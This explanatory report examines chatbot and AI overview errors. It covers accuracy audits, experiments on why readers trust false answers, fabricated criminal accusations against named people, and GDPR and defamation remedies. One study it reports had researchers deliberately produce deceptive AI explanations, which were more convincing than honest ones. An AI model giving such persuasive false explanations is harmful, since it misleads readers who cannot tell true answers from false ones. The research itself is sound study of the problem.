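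The most widely quoted result is that 90% of answers about the midterms were flawed. An answer counts as flawed if it contains a factual error, leans clearly towards one party, or cites a foreign state-controlled outlet, so an accurate and neutral answer that links to the Chinese news agency Xinhua fails. Yet *Voters are using AI to fact-check*, a post in the newsletter Anchor Change, is subtitled "The tools are wrong 90% of the time", although its first paragraph gives the full definition. Its author discloses being one of Forum AI's experts.

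The 90% figure is hard to explain even under the full definition. The factual error rate on elections was about 36%. Across all topics, almost a quarter of responses failed the neutrality check and about 15% cited a state-controlled outlet. Even if no answer failed in more than one way, these rates would give a total failure rate of only about 76%. Either the election answers were much more biased or worse sourced than average, or the source check covers more than state-controlled media. Over 45% of all responses cited a commercial source, such as a retailer or consulting firm, which Forum AI considers risky but not automatically a problem. The 36% figure is much easier to interpret because it counts only factual errors.

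### Questions built on known falsehoods

NewsGuard, a company that sells reliability ratings of news sites and data on false claims, regularly tests ten leading chatbots with prompts built around claims its staff already know to be false. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) reports that the chatbots returned false claims 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier.

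Most questions people ask do not contain a known falsehood, so the 35% does not apply to chatbot answers in general. It is more relevant to someone who has heard a rumour and asks a chatbot about it. The rise from 18% to 35% is also hard to interpret without knowing how often the chatbots declined to answer. A chatbot that starts answering questions it used to decline will repeat more false claims, but it may also correct more. The 35% describes systems from the summer of 2025, which newer models have since replaced.

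### Google's AI overviews

Google shows AI overviews even to users who did not ask for them. *The New York Times* asked Oumi, an AI startup that makes software for checking machine-written claims, to measure the overviews' accuracy. Oumi used questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that Kalai and colleagues also used. It ran 4,326 searches in October 2025, when Google's Gemini 2 model wrote the overviews, and again in February 2026, after an upgrade to Gemini 3.

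Search Engine Land reports that the accuracy of Google's AI Overviews rose from 85% to 91%. Retrieval probably accounts for much of this accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro answered only 71% of the SimpleQA questions correctly without it in February 2026, though the overviews may have used a different version of Gemini 3.

Between October and February, overviews became more accurate, but readers became less likely to be able to confirm a correct one by following its links. Oumi called an overview "ungrounded" if the linked pages did not completely support it. The Decoder reports that the ungrounded share of correct overviews rose from 37% to 56%. Multiplying the accuracy rate by the fully supported share of correct overviews shows that the proportion of all overviews that were both correct and fully supported fell from about 54% to about 40%.

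In a study by Oumi, about one in ten AI Overviews gave a wrong answer. Oumi titled its account "Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy". The 50% refers to overviews containing facts that the linked pages do not support, though many of those facts are true.

Google objected that the study had "serious holes". One limitation is that SimpleQA consists of obscure questions with a single short answer, unlike most people's searches. Ordinary searches might produce fewer errors because many concern well-known subjects, or more errors because some concern a local office or small business that few web pages describe.

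This limitation matters most when somebody multiplies the error rate by the number of searches. TechSpot applied a rate of about one in ten to 5 trillion searches a year and got more than 57 million inaccurate answers an hour, or about 500 billion a year. *Google's AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day* (Chandler, 2026) gives up to 225 billion a year from the same study. TechSpot assumes that every search produces an overview, while Chandler's figure is consistent with overviews on about half of searches. Both also assume that people's searches resemble SimpleQA's questions. The true number is probably very large, but these estimates are too rough to give it even to within a factor of two.

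### Errors that carry a news outlet's name

When an assistant attributes a false claim to a newspaper or broadcaster, it may harm the outlet as well as the reader. The EBU and BBC identify such sourcing errors as a particular concern for publishers. Some answers also presented opinion or satire as fact, which can make a columnist's joke look like the outlet's reporting.

The false claim misinforms readers who believe it, and readers who recognise it as false may conclude that the BBC got its facts wrong and trust it less. Either kind of reader could discover the mistake by opening the original article, but a summary removes much of the reason to do so. Links do not always help either, since more than half of the correct overviews in February linked to pages that would not have let a reader confirm the answer.

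The evidence shows that misattribution is common, at least in the systems of mid-2025, but not how many readers blamed an outlet for something it never published. Lost visits are a separate problem, because accurate summaries can take readers away from a newspaper just as inaccurate ones can. Oumi cites a study in which traffic to media sites fell by more than half between early 2024 and early 2026.

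### Lower rates and wider use

None of these tests goes back to 2023. The evidence from that year is mostly single cases and small trials, such as the five invented references that ChatGPT gave Alkaissi and McFarlane. Comparisons over shorter periods mostly show improvement. At the BBC, the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% in a study published in February 2025 to 37% in the joint study with the EBU. The share of AI overviews that were wrong fell from 15% to 9% in four months.

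The improvement on AA-Omniscience is larger. In November 2025, GPT-5 answered 39% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 81%, so it gave wrong answers to about 49% of all the questions. A year later, GPT-6.2 Astra gave wrong answers to between 12% and 20%. Artificial Analysis had removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so the comparison probably understates the progress. NewsGuard's figures worsened, but they stop in August 2025.

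The total number of wrong answers can rise even when error rates fall, if people ask more questions. For AI overviews, the number of overviews would have to grow by two thirds to cancel the fall in the error rate from 15% to 9%. For questions answered from memory, the use of OpenAI's best model would have to grow 2.4 to 4 times in a year.

News is the area where wider use has most plausibly outweighed the lower error rate. Forum AI cites a Reuters Institute survey in which 6% of people used chatbots for news every week, double the share a year earlier. If the number of questions per user stayed the same, and the share of flawed answers fell as it did at the BBC, the number of flawed answers would have risen by about 45%, and the number without a significant issue would have grown to about 2.6 times its earlier level. These are rough estimates because the periods do not match exactly. Whether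 these readers are worse informed than before therefore depends on where they used to get their news.

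## Why readers accept false answers

A language model assigns an internal probability to each answer it gives, and low-probability answers are wrong more often than high-probability ones, but the reader sees only the text. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how much of this information reaches the reader. They showed people answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, each with the model's explanation, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct.

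For a randomly chosen pair of one correct and one incorrect answer, the models' internal probability was higher for the correct answer 75 to 78% of the time. People who read the ordinary explanations rated the correct answer higher only about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

People also overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. That matters less for current chatbots, because the researchers chose questions that the models got wrong about half the time. People's poor ability to tell right answers from wrong ones is more worrying, because it leaves them unable to catch errors even when errors are rare. When participants answered the questions themselves, they gave the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Most participants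 knew little about the subjects, but people often ask a chatbot because they know little about a subject.

### Length and explanations

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations. The shortest had about nine words and the longest typically had between 64 and 115. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answer but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Detail is often a fair sign that a person knows the subject, because consistent details are hard to invent. But a language model can produce consistent details as easily for a false answer as for a true one.

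In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) measured the effects of explanations and links separately. They gave 308 American adults eight hard questions each, with answers from a fictional chatbot that was wrong half the time. The table shows how often participants submitted the chatbot's answer as their own.

| What came with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
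|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Links | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation and links | 80% | 77% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with both right and wrong answers. For wrong answers, they also cut the share of people who would have asked a follow-up question from 65% to 28%. A follow-up might have exposed the error. Agreement was high even without an explanation, partly because the researchers had picked questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so some participants would have made the same mistake without the chatbot.

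Some of the false explanations contradicted themselves. One answer stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Readers agreed with the false answer 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% of the time when it did not. Readers noticed some contradictions, but they can't detect a false answer this way when its explanation is consistent.

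Explanations can also change what people already believe. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), 1,192 people rated statements from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"), then saw feedback from an AI system and could revise their ratings. Some feedback was only a label, "true" or "false", and some added an explanation written by GPT-3. A wrong label raised belief in false headlines by an estimated 0.71 points, and a wrong explanation raised it by another 0.32. For true headlines, a wrong label lowered belief by an estimated 1.72 points, and a wrong explanation lowered it by another 0.72.

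The researchers produced these falsehoods on purpose, but a reader cannot see whether a false explanation is deliberate, so accidental ones may work in the same way. They may be somewhat less persuasive on average, because the researchers filtered the explanations for quality. (At least one trivia item also seems to be mislabelled. Danry and colleagues count as true the statement that a plane's black box is black, but flight recorders are bright orange. The figures above concern only headlines.)

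People who did well on a test of resisting their first intuition were no better protected against false explanations. People who rated themselves as knowledgeable about the topic of a false headline were slightly more likely to believe it when it came with a false explanation. People were less convinced when an explanation did not logically support its conclusion.

Practice at judging answers may not help much either. Oliveira and colleagues found that evaluators assigned to find faults in chatbots' answers relied more on fluency, structure and plausible citations as the tasks became denser.

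### Citations that few people open

Citations can help readers check an answer, but they can also make it look as if someone has already checked it. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked a chatbot their own questions and rated their trust in its answers. Each answer had zero, one or five citations, and some of the citations were random ones from other people's questions. Even random citations raised trust, though less than relevant ones did, and five citations raised it no more than one did.

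Participants could see a citation's web address just by moving the mouse over a number. They did so for 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations, or about 10%. They trusted those answers less, but it is unclear whether checking lowered their trust or doubt led them to check.

In the 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues, by contrast, links lowered agreement with wrong answers from 78% to 68%. The links mostly led to accurate and relevant pages, so people who opened them could find the right answer. Yet 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When the chatbot was wrong, people who opened a link gave the right answer only 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links and ignored them. Opening a link seems to help, although the people who did so may already have been more careful.

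People also overstate how much they check. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) recorded link clicks on roughly a third of answers, but participants said they had read the linked sources for about two thirds. One participant assumed an answer was right if a link's title agreed with it.

### One answer in place of a list of links

In the same 2024 experiment, 404 participants answered yes-or-no medical questions and could use any resources they liked. One group saw no AI answers. The others saw answers based on real ones from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, half of which were wrong. People without AI answers reported doing their own web search for 93% of the questions, compared with 19% in the group that saw the AI answers in their ordinary form.

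When the AI answer was wrong, 33% of those who saw it answered correctly, compared with 65% of those who searched for themselves. When it was right, 89% of those who saw it answered correctly, compared with 78% of those who searched. A wrong answer lowered accuracy about three times as much as a right answer raised it, so an AI system would have to be right about 75% of the time for its users to do as well as people who searched for themselves. Google's AI overviews were right 91% of the time in Oumi's test. If people treated the overviews in the same way, they would answer correctly more often on average than by searching, though a wrong overview would still make them less likely to answer correctly.

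Someone reading a list of search results has to choose between sources, and any disagreement between them is a reason to look further. A single answer hides that disagreement. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of experiments on how people use AI answers, points out that people seldom ask whether a cooperative speaker is telling the truth unless something prompts them. It also describes an experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues in which people choosing a car found a search tool based on a language model more satisfying than ordinary search, even when the tool led them to less accurate decisions.

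Checking also takes time. In the 2025 experiment, people spent about two minutes on a question when they opened a link and one minute when they did not. If 5% of answers are wrong, a reader who spends an extra minute checking each answer will spend about twenty minutes for every error, and may still miss it. Skipping the check is reasonable for a trivia question but not for a voting deadline or a drug dose. Each check is less likely to find an error when the model is more accurate, which supports the concern of Weidinger and colleagues that people rely more on such models.

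### Answers that admit doubt

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that language models systematically fail to convey their uncertainty, which encourages people to rely on wrong answers. In the medical experiment, Kim and colleagues tested one remedy by beginning some answers with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but". When the AI was wrong, people who saw such phrases on half of its answers were right 52% of the time if the answer was hedged and 44% if it was not. Hedging lowered their accuracy only from 92% to 89% on questions the AI got right. Even with the hedge, they did worse on the questions the AI got wrong than people without any AI, who were right 65% of the time.

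The effect depended on how the hedge was worded. "It's not clear, but" also helped readers when the AI was wrong, but it lowered their accuracy from 95% to 83% when the AI was right. First-person hedges made people less willing to use the system, which is a drawback for the developer.

Kim and colleagues attached the hedges at random, so the hedges did not indicate which answers were wrong. Steyvers and colleagues estimated the effect of better-placed hedges by keeping only the ratings in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence. In that subset, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate, perhaps because readers who doubt an answer still have to find the right one.

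### Disclaimers

A notice such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes" appears below true and false answers alike, so readers can't use it to tell which answers are false. Blanchard and colleagues found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they reviewed. In a randomized trial by Kıyak and colleagues, the ChatGPT notice did not significantly affect whether medical students followed the chatbot's diagnostic advice. Spearing and colleagues gave people reasons to distrust AI as a source. People's general trust in AI fell, but specific pieces of AI-generated misinformation influenced them as much as before.

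*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested three ways to help people follow a language model's good advice and reject its bad advice. In the experiment, 400 people answered questions, read the model's advice and then answered again. A permanent notice urging them to verify the advice helped on logic puzzles, but not when they estimated the number of beans in a jar. The participants had already committed to an answer and earned a bonus for being right, so they had more reason to heed a warning than most chatbot users do. The other two measures, highlighting uncertain words and giving only an indirect answer, mainly made people rely less on both good and bad advice.

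Moving the disclaimer may not help. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, showed 52 people short advisory texts with a disclaimer at the top, at the end in plain or bold type, or not at all, and found that its position had no significant effect. Some participants even took a disclaimer as a sign of honesty. This evidence is weak because the sample is small and the ratings can hardly have measured influence. People who saw no disclaimer still rated its influence on them at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 3.4 for those who saw the bold version.

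Long answers make the problem worse. Suppose an answer makes ten claims, one of which is false. A notice at the bottom doesn't identify the false one, and readers see it only after reading the answer, if at all. A reader who heeds it may have to check all ten claims, nine of which will turn out to be true. Even hedges within the text leave much of the work to readers, who still have to decide which uncertain parts of a long answer matter for their task and what to do about them (*U-Lens*, 2026).

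Specific warnings are more promising than general ones. Blanchard and colleagues cite a study by Cabrera and colleagues in which descriptions of where an AI system tends to fail helped people detect its errors in three kinds of task. An example would be a notice that the system often gives outdated voter registration dates.

But marking uncertainty in individual parts of an answer can backfire. In the experiment in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking uncertain pieces of text about one word long made people agree with the AI more often. Marking uncertain relations instead led people to open fewer links and run fewer searches. They may have treated the markings as a substitute for checking and assumed that the unmarked parts were reliable.

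### Distrust and reliance

Surveys seem to contradict these experiments, because they find that many people are wary of AI. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026 for the Pew Research Center report *Americans and AI 2026*. Four in ten expected AI to harm society over the next 20 years, and far fewer expected it to do good. Yet about half used chatbots, and six in ten read AI summaries in search results. Three in ten thought chatbots helped keep them informed, and only 5% thought the opposite. Adults under 30 were more pessimistic about AI than older adults, even though younger adults use chatbots more.

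Some people distrust chatbots enough to avoid them. Most of those who did not use chatbots gave possible inaccuracies as a reason. In August 2025, three quarters of American adults never got news from chatbots, according to the Pew Research Center. But people who avoid chatbots can still see AI overviews in search results.

Experiments also provide evidence that people discount AI advice. Bo and colleagues cite cases in which people did worse because they ignored a language model's advice. In the 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues, participants rejected a third of the correct answers that came without an explanation or links. Blanchard and colleagues describe a medical trial by Bean and colleagues with 1,298 participants. The language models identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases when tested alone, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than people using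 their ordinary resources. That gap may reflect poor communication between person and chatbot as well as distrust. Discounting advice protects people only if they discount false answers more than true ones, and the results of Steyvers and colleagues suggest they are bad at distinguishing the two.

People can distrust AI and still rely on it, because trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) takes this distinction from research on how people use machines. Someone answering a survey about AI may think of job losses, privacy or famous mistakes. When the same person asks an AI what time a pharmacy closes, they see a plausible answer and have little reason to spend another minute on it. People can also act on an answer they only half believe, because they need to decide and have nothing better. The harm formula leaves out such cases, since it counts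 the use of an error only after someone has believed it. Blanchard and colleagues report that when Liu and colleagues planted false information in a language model's answers to 77 people, those who relied on the model most sometimes hesitated over the false information and then accepted it.

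## False statements about private people and businesses

A false answer can harm a person who took no part in the conversation and may never hear of it. The best-known cases involve accusations of crime or misconduct. The errors arose in different ways, which affects how easily a reader could have caught them.

### A crime invented outright

Wachter and colleagues cite the case of Jonathan Turley, a law professor. In 2023 another law professor, Eugene Volokh, asked ChatGPT for examples of sexual harassment at American law schools. ChatGPT gave five, all with realistic details and citations, and three appeared to be false, according to a *Washington Post* report excerpted in the AI Incident Database. In one, ChatGPT placed Turley at Georgetown University and accused him of making sexual comments to a student and trying to touch her on a trip to Alaska, quoting a *Washington Post* article of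 21 March 2018.

The newspaper could not find that article. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT falsely accuses law prof of sexual harassment; is libel suit possible?* reports that Turley teaches at George Washington University, has never taken students on a class trip, and has never been accused of sexual harassment. A reader could have caught the fabrication by looking for the article.

Web search did not prevent the error. Clayton Utz's *It's not a lie, says generative AI* reports that Bing, given the same query, repeated the accusation and cited as proof the opinion piece Turley had written about being falsely accused. The press treated the accusation as false, and nobody has shown that Turley lost work or income because of it.

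### Witnesses and reporters described as offenders

Before Brian Hood became mayor of Hepburn Shire, near Melbourne, in 2022, he helped expose a foreign bribery scandal at a subsidiary of Australia's central bank. A court commended his courage (University of Technology Sydney [UTS], 2024). *Can a ‘bot’ be held accountable for defamatory statements?* (Sands, 2023) reports that ChatGPT gave false answers in which Hood had pleaded guilty to bribery and gone to prison.

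Hood learned of the accusation from members of the public, according to Reuters' *Australian mayor readies world's first defamation lawsuit over ChatGPT content* (2023). Other people had therefore read it, though those who told him may have been the ones who doubted it. He announced plans to sue OpenAI and later dropped them. He told The Courier, a local newspaper, that the case would have cost tens of thousands of dollars, which he could not afford. There is no evidence that he lost votes or income because of the accusation.

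Martin Bernklau is a German journalist who covered trials at the Tübingen district court for decades. Microsoft's Copilot described him as a convicted child abuser, a participant in a prison escape and an undertaker who exploited grieving women, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft's Copilot falsely accuses court reporter of crimes he covered*. Bernklau suspects that the system combined his name with the crimes he had reported on. Microsoft could delete the entries only temporarily, and prosecutors declined to bring charges.

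His explanation is plausible, and it fits Hood's case too. In a trial report, the names of the witnesses and the journalist appear close to words for the crime. A model that has learned which words occur together can link a person to the crime but get their role wrong. This error is harder to catch than an invented article, because a reader who looks up Hood's name will find real articles about bribery and has to read far enough to learn what his role was.

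### Two people merged into one

Google's AI overview falsely described Ashley MacIsaac, a Canadian fiddler, as a sex offender. According to his court claim, the false convictions included sexual assault, luring a child online and assault causing bodily harm (105.9 The Region, 2026). He was due to play at the Sipekne'katik First Nation in Nova Scotia in December 2025, but the claim says community members saw the overview and complained (Unpublished, *Ashley MacIsaac sues Google for $1.5M over AI Overview sex-crime mixup*, 2026). The First Nation confronted him with the summary, cancelled the concert and later apologised publicly (Narcity, *Ashley MacIsaac files civil lawsuit against Google*).

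The overview most likely merged MacIsaac with someone else. The false record was specific, including 20 years on a sex offender registry, though the invented accusation against Turley was specific too. A search for a name may return pages about two people, and a model that combines them into one biography can cite a real source for each sentence. A reader who opens the link then finds a genuine report of a conviction, and has to notice that the age, town or occupation does not match to catch the error.

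Of these cases, MacIsaac's has by far the best evidence of harm. People believed the error and acted on it, and he lost a concert. The apology is important evidence because it came from the organisation that had relied on the overview. The size of the loss is much less certain. MacIsaac sought $1.5 million, partly for "foreseeable republication" (Irish Examiner, *Canadian fiddler sues Google*), but he ended the lawsuit on 29 July 2026 before any court had assessed the damage.

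### A false crime with real family details

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role and no criminal record, asked ChatGPT who he was. The answer was that two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, had died in a pond near their home in Trondheim in December 2020, and that he was serving 21 years for murdering them and trying to murder his third son. *Complaint* (2025), by noyb, a non-profit organisation in Vienna that brings data protection cases, reproduces the answer.

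Holmen does come from Trondheim and have three sons, and noyb describes the age gap in ChatGPT's answer as eerily similar to the real one. The organisation could not determine why ChatGPT invented the story, according to an article excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The model may have learned some of these details in training, but chance could also explain part of the match. An invented story about a Norwegian family is likely to include a town and some children. When many people look themselves up, a few will get a story that matches their own details, and those people are also the most likely to complain.

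Wherever they came from, the real details make the accusation more dangerous. A neighbour who knows that Holmen has three sons in Trondheim would see that those parts are correct and might trust the rest. The answer called him "the father of two young boys" before mentioning a third son, but the experiment by Kim and colleagues found that many readers miss such contradictions.

Holmen told noyb that his greatest fear was that someone could read the answer and believe it. The answer clearly distressed him, but the complaint identifies nobody else who had seen it before he made it public, so the harm to his reputation was a risk rather than a documented loss.

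### Why the victim may never find out

Hood and MacIsaac learned of the false statements from other people, and Holmen found his when he happened to ask about himself. Cases become known only through discoveries like these, so the known cases probably over-represent people with a public profile, whose acquaintances or audiences notice the errors and who can get a newspaper to report them.

The subject of a false newspaper report can find it and ask the publisher to correct it, but a chatbot's answer usually appears only in one user's private conversation. A user who believes the answer has little reason to ask the subject about it. An employer may choose another applicant, and a customer who reads that a company is in legal trouble may hire a competitor.

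Answers also vary between attempts. Suppose a chatbot makes a false accusation in 5% of its answers about someone. If that person checks once, they have a 95% chance of missing it, and they would need to ask 59 times to have a 95% chance of seeing it. If 40 employers, neighbours and acquaintances each ask once, about two of them will read the accusation. The rate could also depend on the wording of the question, and the victim does not know what others have asked.

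This variation also makes it harder to complain. OpenAI told Canada's privacy regulators that it must confirm its model produced an error before correcting it, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026). A victim who has heard about an answer but has no copy may be unable to reproduce it. A false answer can also remain available in a saved conversation after the model has stopped repeating it, as happened with ChatGPT's story about Holmen.

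OpenAI also argued that private people seldom appear in ChatGPT's answers because they rarely appear in its training text. In a fuller account of the investigation, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada replied that ChatGPT, unlike a traditional search engine, can fabricate personal information. OpenAI's argument is reasonable for true information, since a model cannot reveal an address it never learned, but much weaker for false information, because models tend to guess when they have little training text on a subject. ChatGPT gave a detailed biography of Holmen, for example, even though he was a private person.

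### Correcting a model without a record to edit

Training a language model adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, which together produce text on every subject, so there is no separate entry for Holmen that an engineer could change. OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that "untraining" a model to stop it from using or producing particular personal information is not currently feasible.

It is hard to search a model's training text for everything about one person. In June 2023, someone in the Netherlands asked OpenAI for all the personal data it had used to train its models. *Record of Amicable Resolution for the Purpose of EDPB Guidelines 06/2022* (2025), from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, describes the reply. OpenAI said its training data has no index of people. It could search for a specific identifier, such as an email address, but that would miss other passages about the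 same person. It found no instance of this person's address and promised to filter their verified details out of future training.

Filtering the training text can remove a false rumour that the model might otherwise repeat. It does much less against fabrication, because a model can generate a false murder accusation against Holmen even if no web page contains one. Removing true information about him could even leave the model with less information to draw on, so it would also have to learn not to answer when it doesn't know enough. OpenAI has since built a tool that masks names and other personal details before training, which protects privacy but raises the same problem.

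OpenAI can now also respond to a correction request by prompting ChatGPT to search the web for current information about the person. noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) credits web search with ending the false story about Holmen. But Bing, Copilot and Google's AI overviews also drew on web pages when they accused Turley, Bernklau and MacIsaac. Search therefore seems to help most when the model would otherwise have invented a story, and least when it turns up pages about a namesake or someone else's crime.

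Retraining the whole model is the most thorough option, and noyb argues that only this would let a person be sure the false data had gone. But retraining is very expensive, and the new model could produce a different false accusation. In its formal request, noyb instead asked for "fine-tuning", further training that adjusts an existing model, to stop inaccurate answers about Holmen.

### The side effects of blocking a name

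When OpenAI cannot correct an error any other way, it adds the person's verified details to a blocklist that keeps them out of ChatGPT's answers. This can stop a known accusation quickly without changing the model. 404 Media reported in late 2024 that ChatGPT failed when asked about certain names, including Turley's and "David Mayer".

If a filter matches only a name, a block meant for one David Mayer would affect the many other men who share it. The filter also hides true information. A student asking about Turley's legal writing would get no answer, and neither would someone checking whether the harassment story was false. The block could also interrupt unrelated work, such as summarising a document or sorting a class list that contains the name.

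Blocks can also be too narrow. A block on the name "Brian Hood" might not catch a question that refers to him only as the mayor of Hepburn Shire. Some readers may also take a refusal to answer as a sign that the person has something to hide, which would harm the reputation the block was meant to protect.

OpenAI has since developed a way to block individual details about a public figure while leaving the rest available. This is a clear improvement for someone with one wrong fact in their biography. It works less well against fabrications, because blocking a made-up murder conviction does not prevent the model from generating a made-up fraud conviction later.

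The Canadian regulators also found that OpenAI acts on a request only when it can verify that the information relates to the requester, which is often impossible if the requester has a common name. People with common names are also particularly likely to be confused with somebody else, so this form of correction can fail people who are especially likely to need it.

### The duty of accuracy in European law

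The radio host Mark Walters, the activist Robby Starbuck and the solar company Wolf River Electric all sued for defamation over AI-generated statements. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which also applies in Norway, gives people another legal option that does not require proof that a false statement damaged their reputation. It protects information about identifiable living people but not about companies, so businesses have to rely on other laws.

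Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. An organisation that controls the data must take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. Article 16 gives people the right to demand a correction, and Article 15 lets them ask what data an organisation holds about them. Fines can reach 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

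These rules cover a chatbot's invented statement only if it is personal data. Meyerdierks and Jansen, in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (2026), argue that this depends on whether the statement appears factual or fictional. A comic story about a named person might fall outside the rules, but the answer about Holmen looked like a biography and contained enough real details to identify him.

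OpenAI warns users that answers may be inaccurate because machine learning is probabilistic. noyb treats this as an admission that the company cannot comply with the law, and argues that a disclaimer does not remove its duty to do so. The experiments on disclaimers support noyb's objection on practical grounds, since general warnings did little to stop people from relying on false answers.

The harder dispute is over what counts as a correction. noyb argues that blocking an answer only hides the false data while the company continues to process it internally. OpenAI replies that its models do not store copies of the information they learned from. noyb's argument is fairly strong for a wrong birth date that a model gives every time, because something in the weights consistently produces that date. It is weaker for an accusation that appears once and differs on the next attempt, since there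 may be no stable false record to erase. OpenAI could also use the words "every reasonable step" to argue that search and blocking are all it can reasonably do.

noyb would answer that a technical limit is no excuse. When it announced its first complaint against OpenAI, it argued that a system without accurate and transparent results "cannot be used to generate data about individuals", as AI News reported. Taken literally, that would stop chatbots from answering questions about people, because none is free of errors. Users would lose many true answers along with the false ones. A narrower rule, under which a chatbot must abstain or cite a matching source before accusing a named person of a crime, would avoid much of that cost.

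### What has come of the complaints

noyb filed its first complaint in Austria in April 2024, over a public figure's wrong date of birth. OpenAI replied that it could block the date on certain prompts but could not correct it. The error is trivial beside a false murder conviction, but it makes a cleaner legal test, because there is one correct value and no doubt about what rectification would mean. The case passed to the Irish regulator and was still pending in December 2025, according to noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*.

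noyb then filed the Holmen complaint in Norway in March 2025. It asked the regulator to order OpenAI to delete the false output and fine-tune the model, and suggested a fine. OpenAI had answered Holmen's own complaint with a template reply. noyb tried to keep the case in Norway by naming OpenAI's American company, and argued that the Dublin office was mainly a sales operation with no real power over the model. The Irish regulator took the lead anyway, and noyb still listed the case as pending in late November 2026.

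The Dutch request for training data shows how slow this process can be. The complaint reached Ireland's Data Protection Commission in April 2024, and the commission first wrote to OpenAI about it in September. OpenAI's first reply did not satisfy the complainant, and OpenAI then sent a further explanation. The complainant did not respond to the commission's final letter, and the commission recorded the matter as amicably resolved without ruling on whether OpenAI had met its duties.

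Italy's regulator fined OpenAI in 2024, partly for failing to report a data breach. In March 2026 the Court of Rome annulled the order on jurisdictional grounds without examining the alleged violations, as ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) explains. The court held that Italy lost its authority to act once OpenAI's Irish establishment was recognized. *Establish, Then Escape*, an article on the European Law Blog, disputes that reasoning and describes the fine as the only one imposed under the GDPR over the launch of a generative AI system.

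Canadian regulators have gone further on accuracy, under their own laws. In May 2026 the federal, Alberta and British Columbia offices found that OpenAI had failed to meet its accuracy obligations for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The company had tested the models on subjects like mathematics and history, but had not checked how accurate they generally were about individuals. OpenAI disagreed with most of the findings, and it had already retired both models. For GPT-5 it introduced tests that include factual questions about people and biographical summaries. But the summaries are of notable figures, and a model has far more text to learn from about them than about someone like Holmen.

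## Who is legally liable for a false statement

A person can use data protection law to demand a correction, but people and businesses that want compensation for a damaged reputation usually sue for defamation. In most of these cases, the parties dispute whether the company behind the AI system is responsible for the statement, not whether the statement was false.

### The elements of defamation

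The law firm Quinn Emanuel's memorandum *Defamation in the AI Era* lists what someone suing for defamation in the United States must prove: that the defendant made a false statement of fact about them, published it to someone else, was at fault, and harmed their reputation.

It is usually easy to prove that a statement is false. Court records, for example, can disprove an invented conviction. It is harder to decide whether a reasonable reader would take the statement as fact. AI companies argue that a reasonable reader should not, because the companies warn about errors.

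"Publication" requires only that one other person receives the statement, so a chatbot's answer to a single user can be enough. But a court could treat the user who wrote the prompt, rather than the company, as the speaker. Courts presume that somebody read a false story printed in a newspaper, but someone suing over a chatbot's answer may have to find a user who saw it.

A private person generally has to prove negligence, meaning the defendant did not take reasonable care. A public figure has to prove "actual malice", meaning the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was true. Both tests assume a human speaker. An editor can doubt a story before printing it, but nobody at OpenAI reads ChatGPT's answer before the user does. The lawyers Funk and Anderson suggest in *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* (Bloomberg Government, 2025)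 that courts may look at the company's conduct instead. A company could be reckless in designing or releasing a model, or in failing to correct false statements after a complaint.

Damage is hard to prove when the people who believed a statement never mention it to the person it was about. Courts sometimes presume damage, for instance when the statement accuses someone of a crime. But if the statement involves a matter of public concern, even a private person may have to prove actual malice to benefit from that presumption.

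### Walters v. OpenAI

Few courts have applied these tests to AI. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* counts at least six American AI defamation lawsuits in two years. Most of the known cases have settled or are still in progress, according to the law firm Haynes Boone. The aerospace educator Jeffery Battle sued Microsoft after Bing presented him and Jeffrey Battle, a convicted terrorist, as the same person. A court sent the dispute to arbitration, which is private and may never produce a published ruling. Another case, over an AI overview that said a man was serving a life sentence for multiple murders, was pending in Illinois in November 2025 (Mealey's *Parties Brief Court On AI Overview Murder Defamation Case Issues* (2025)).

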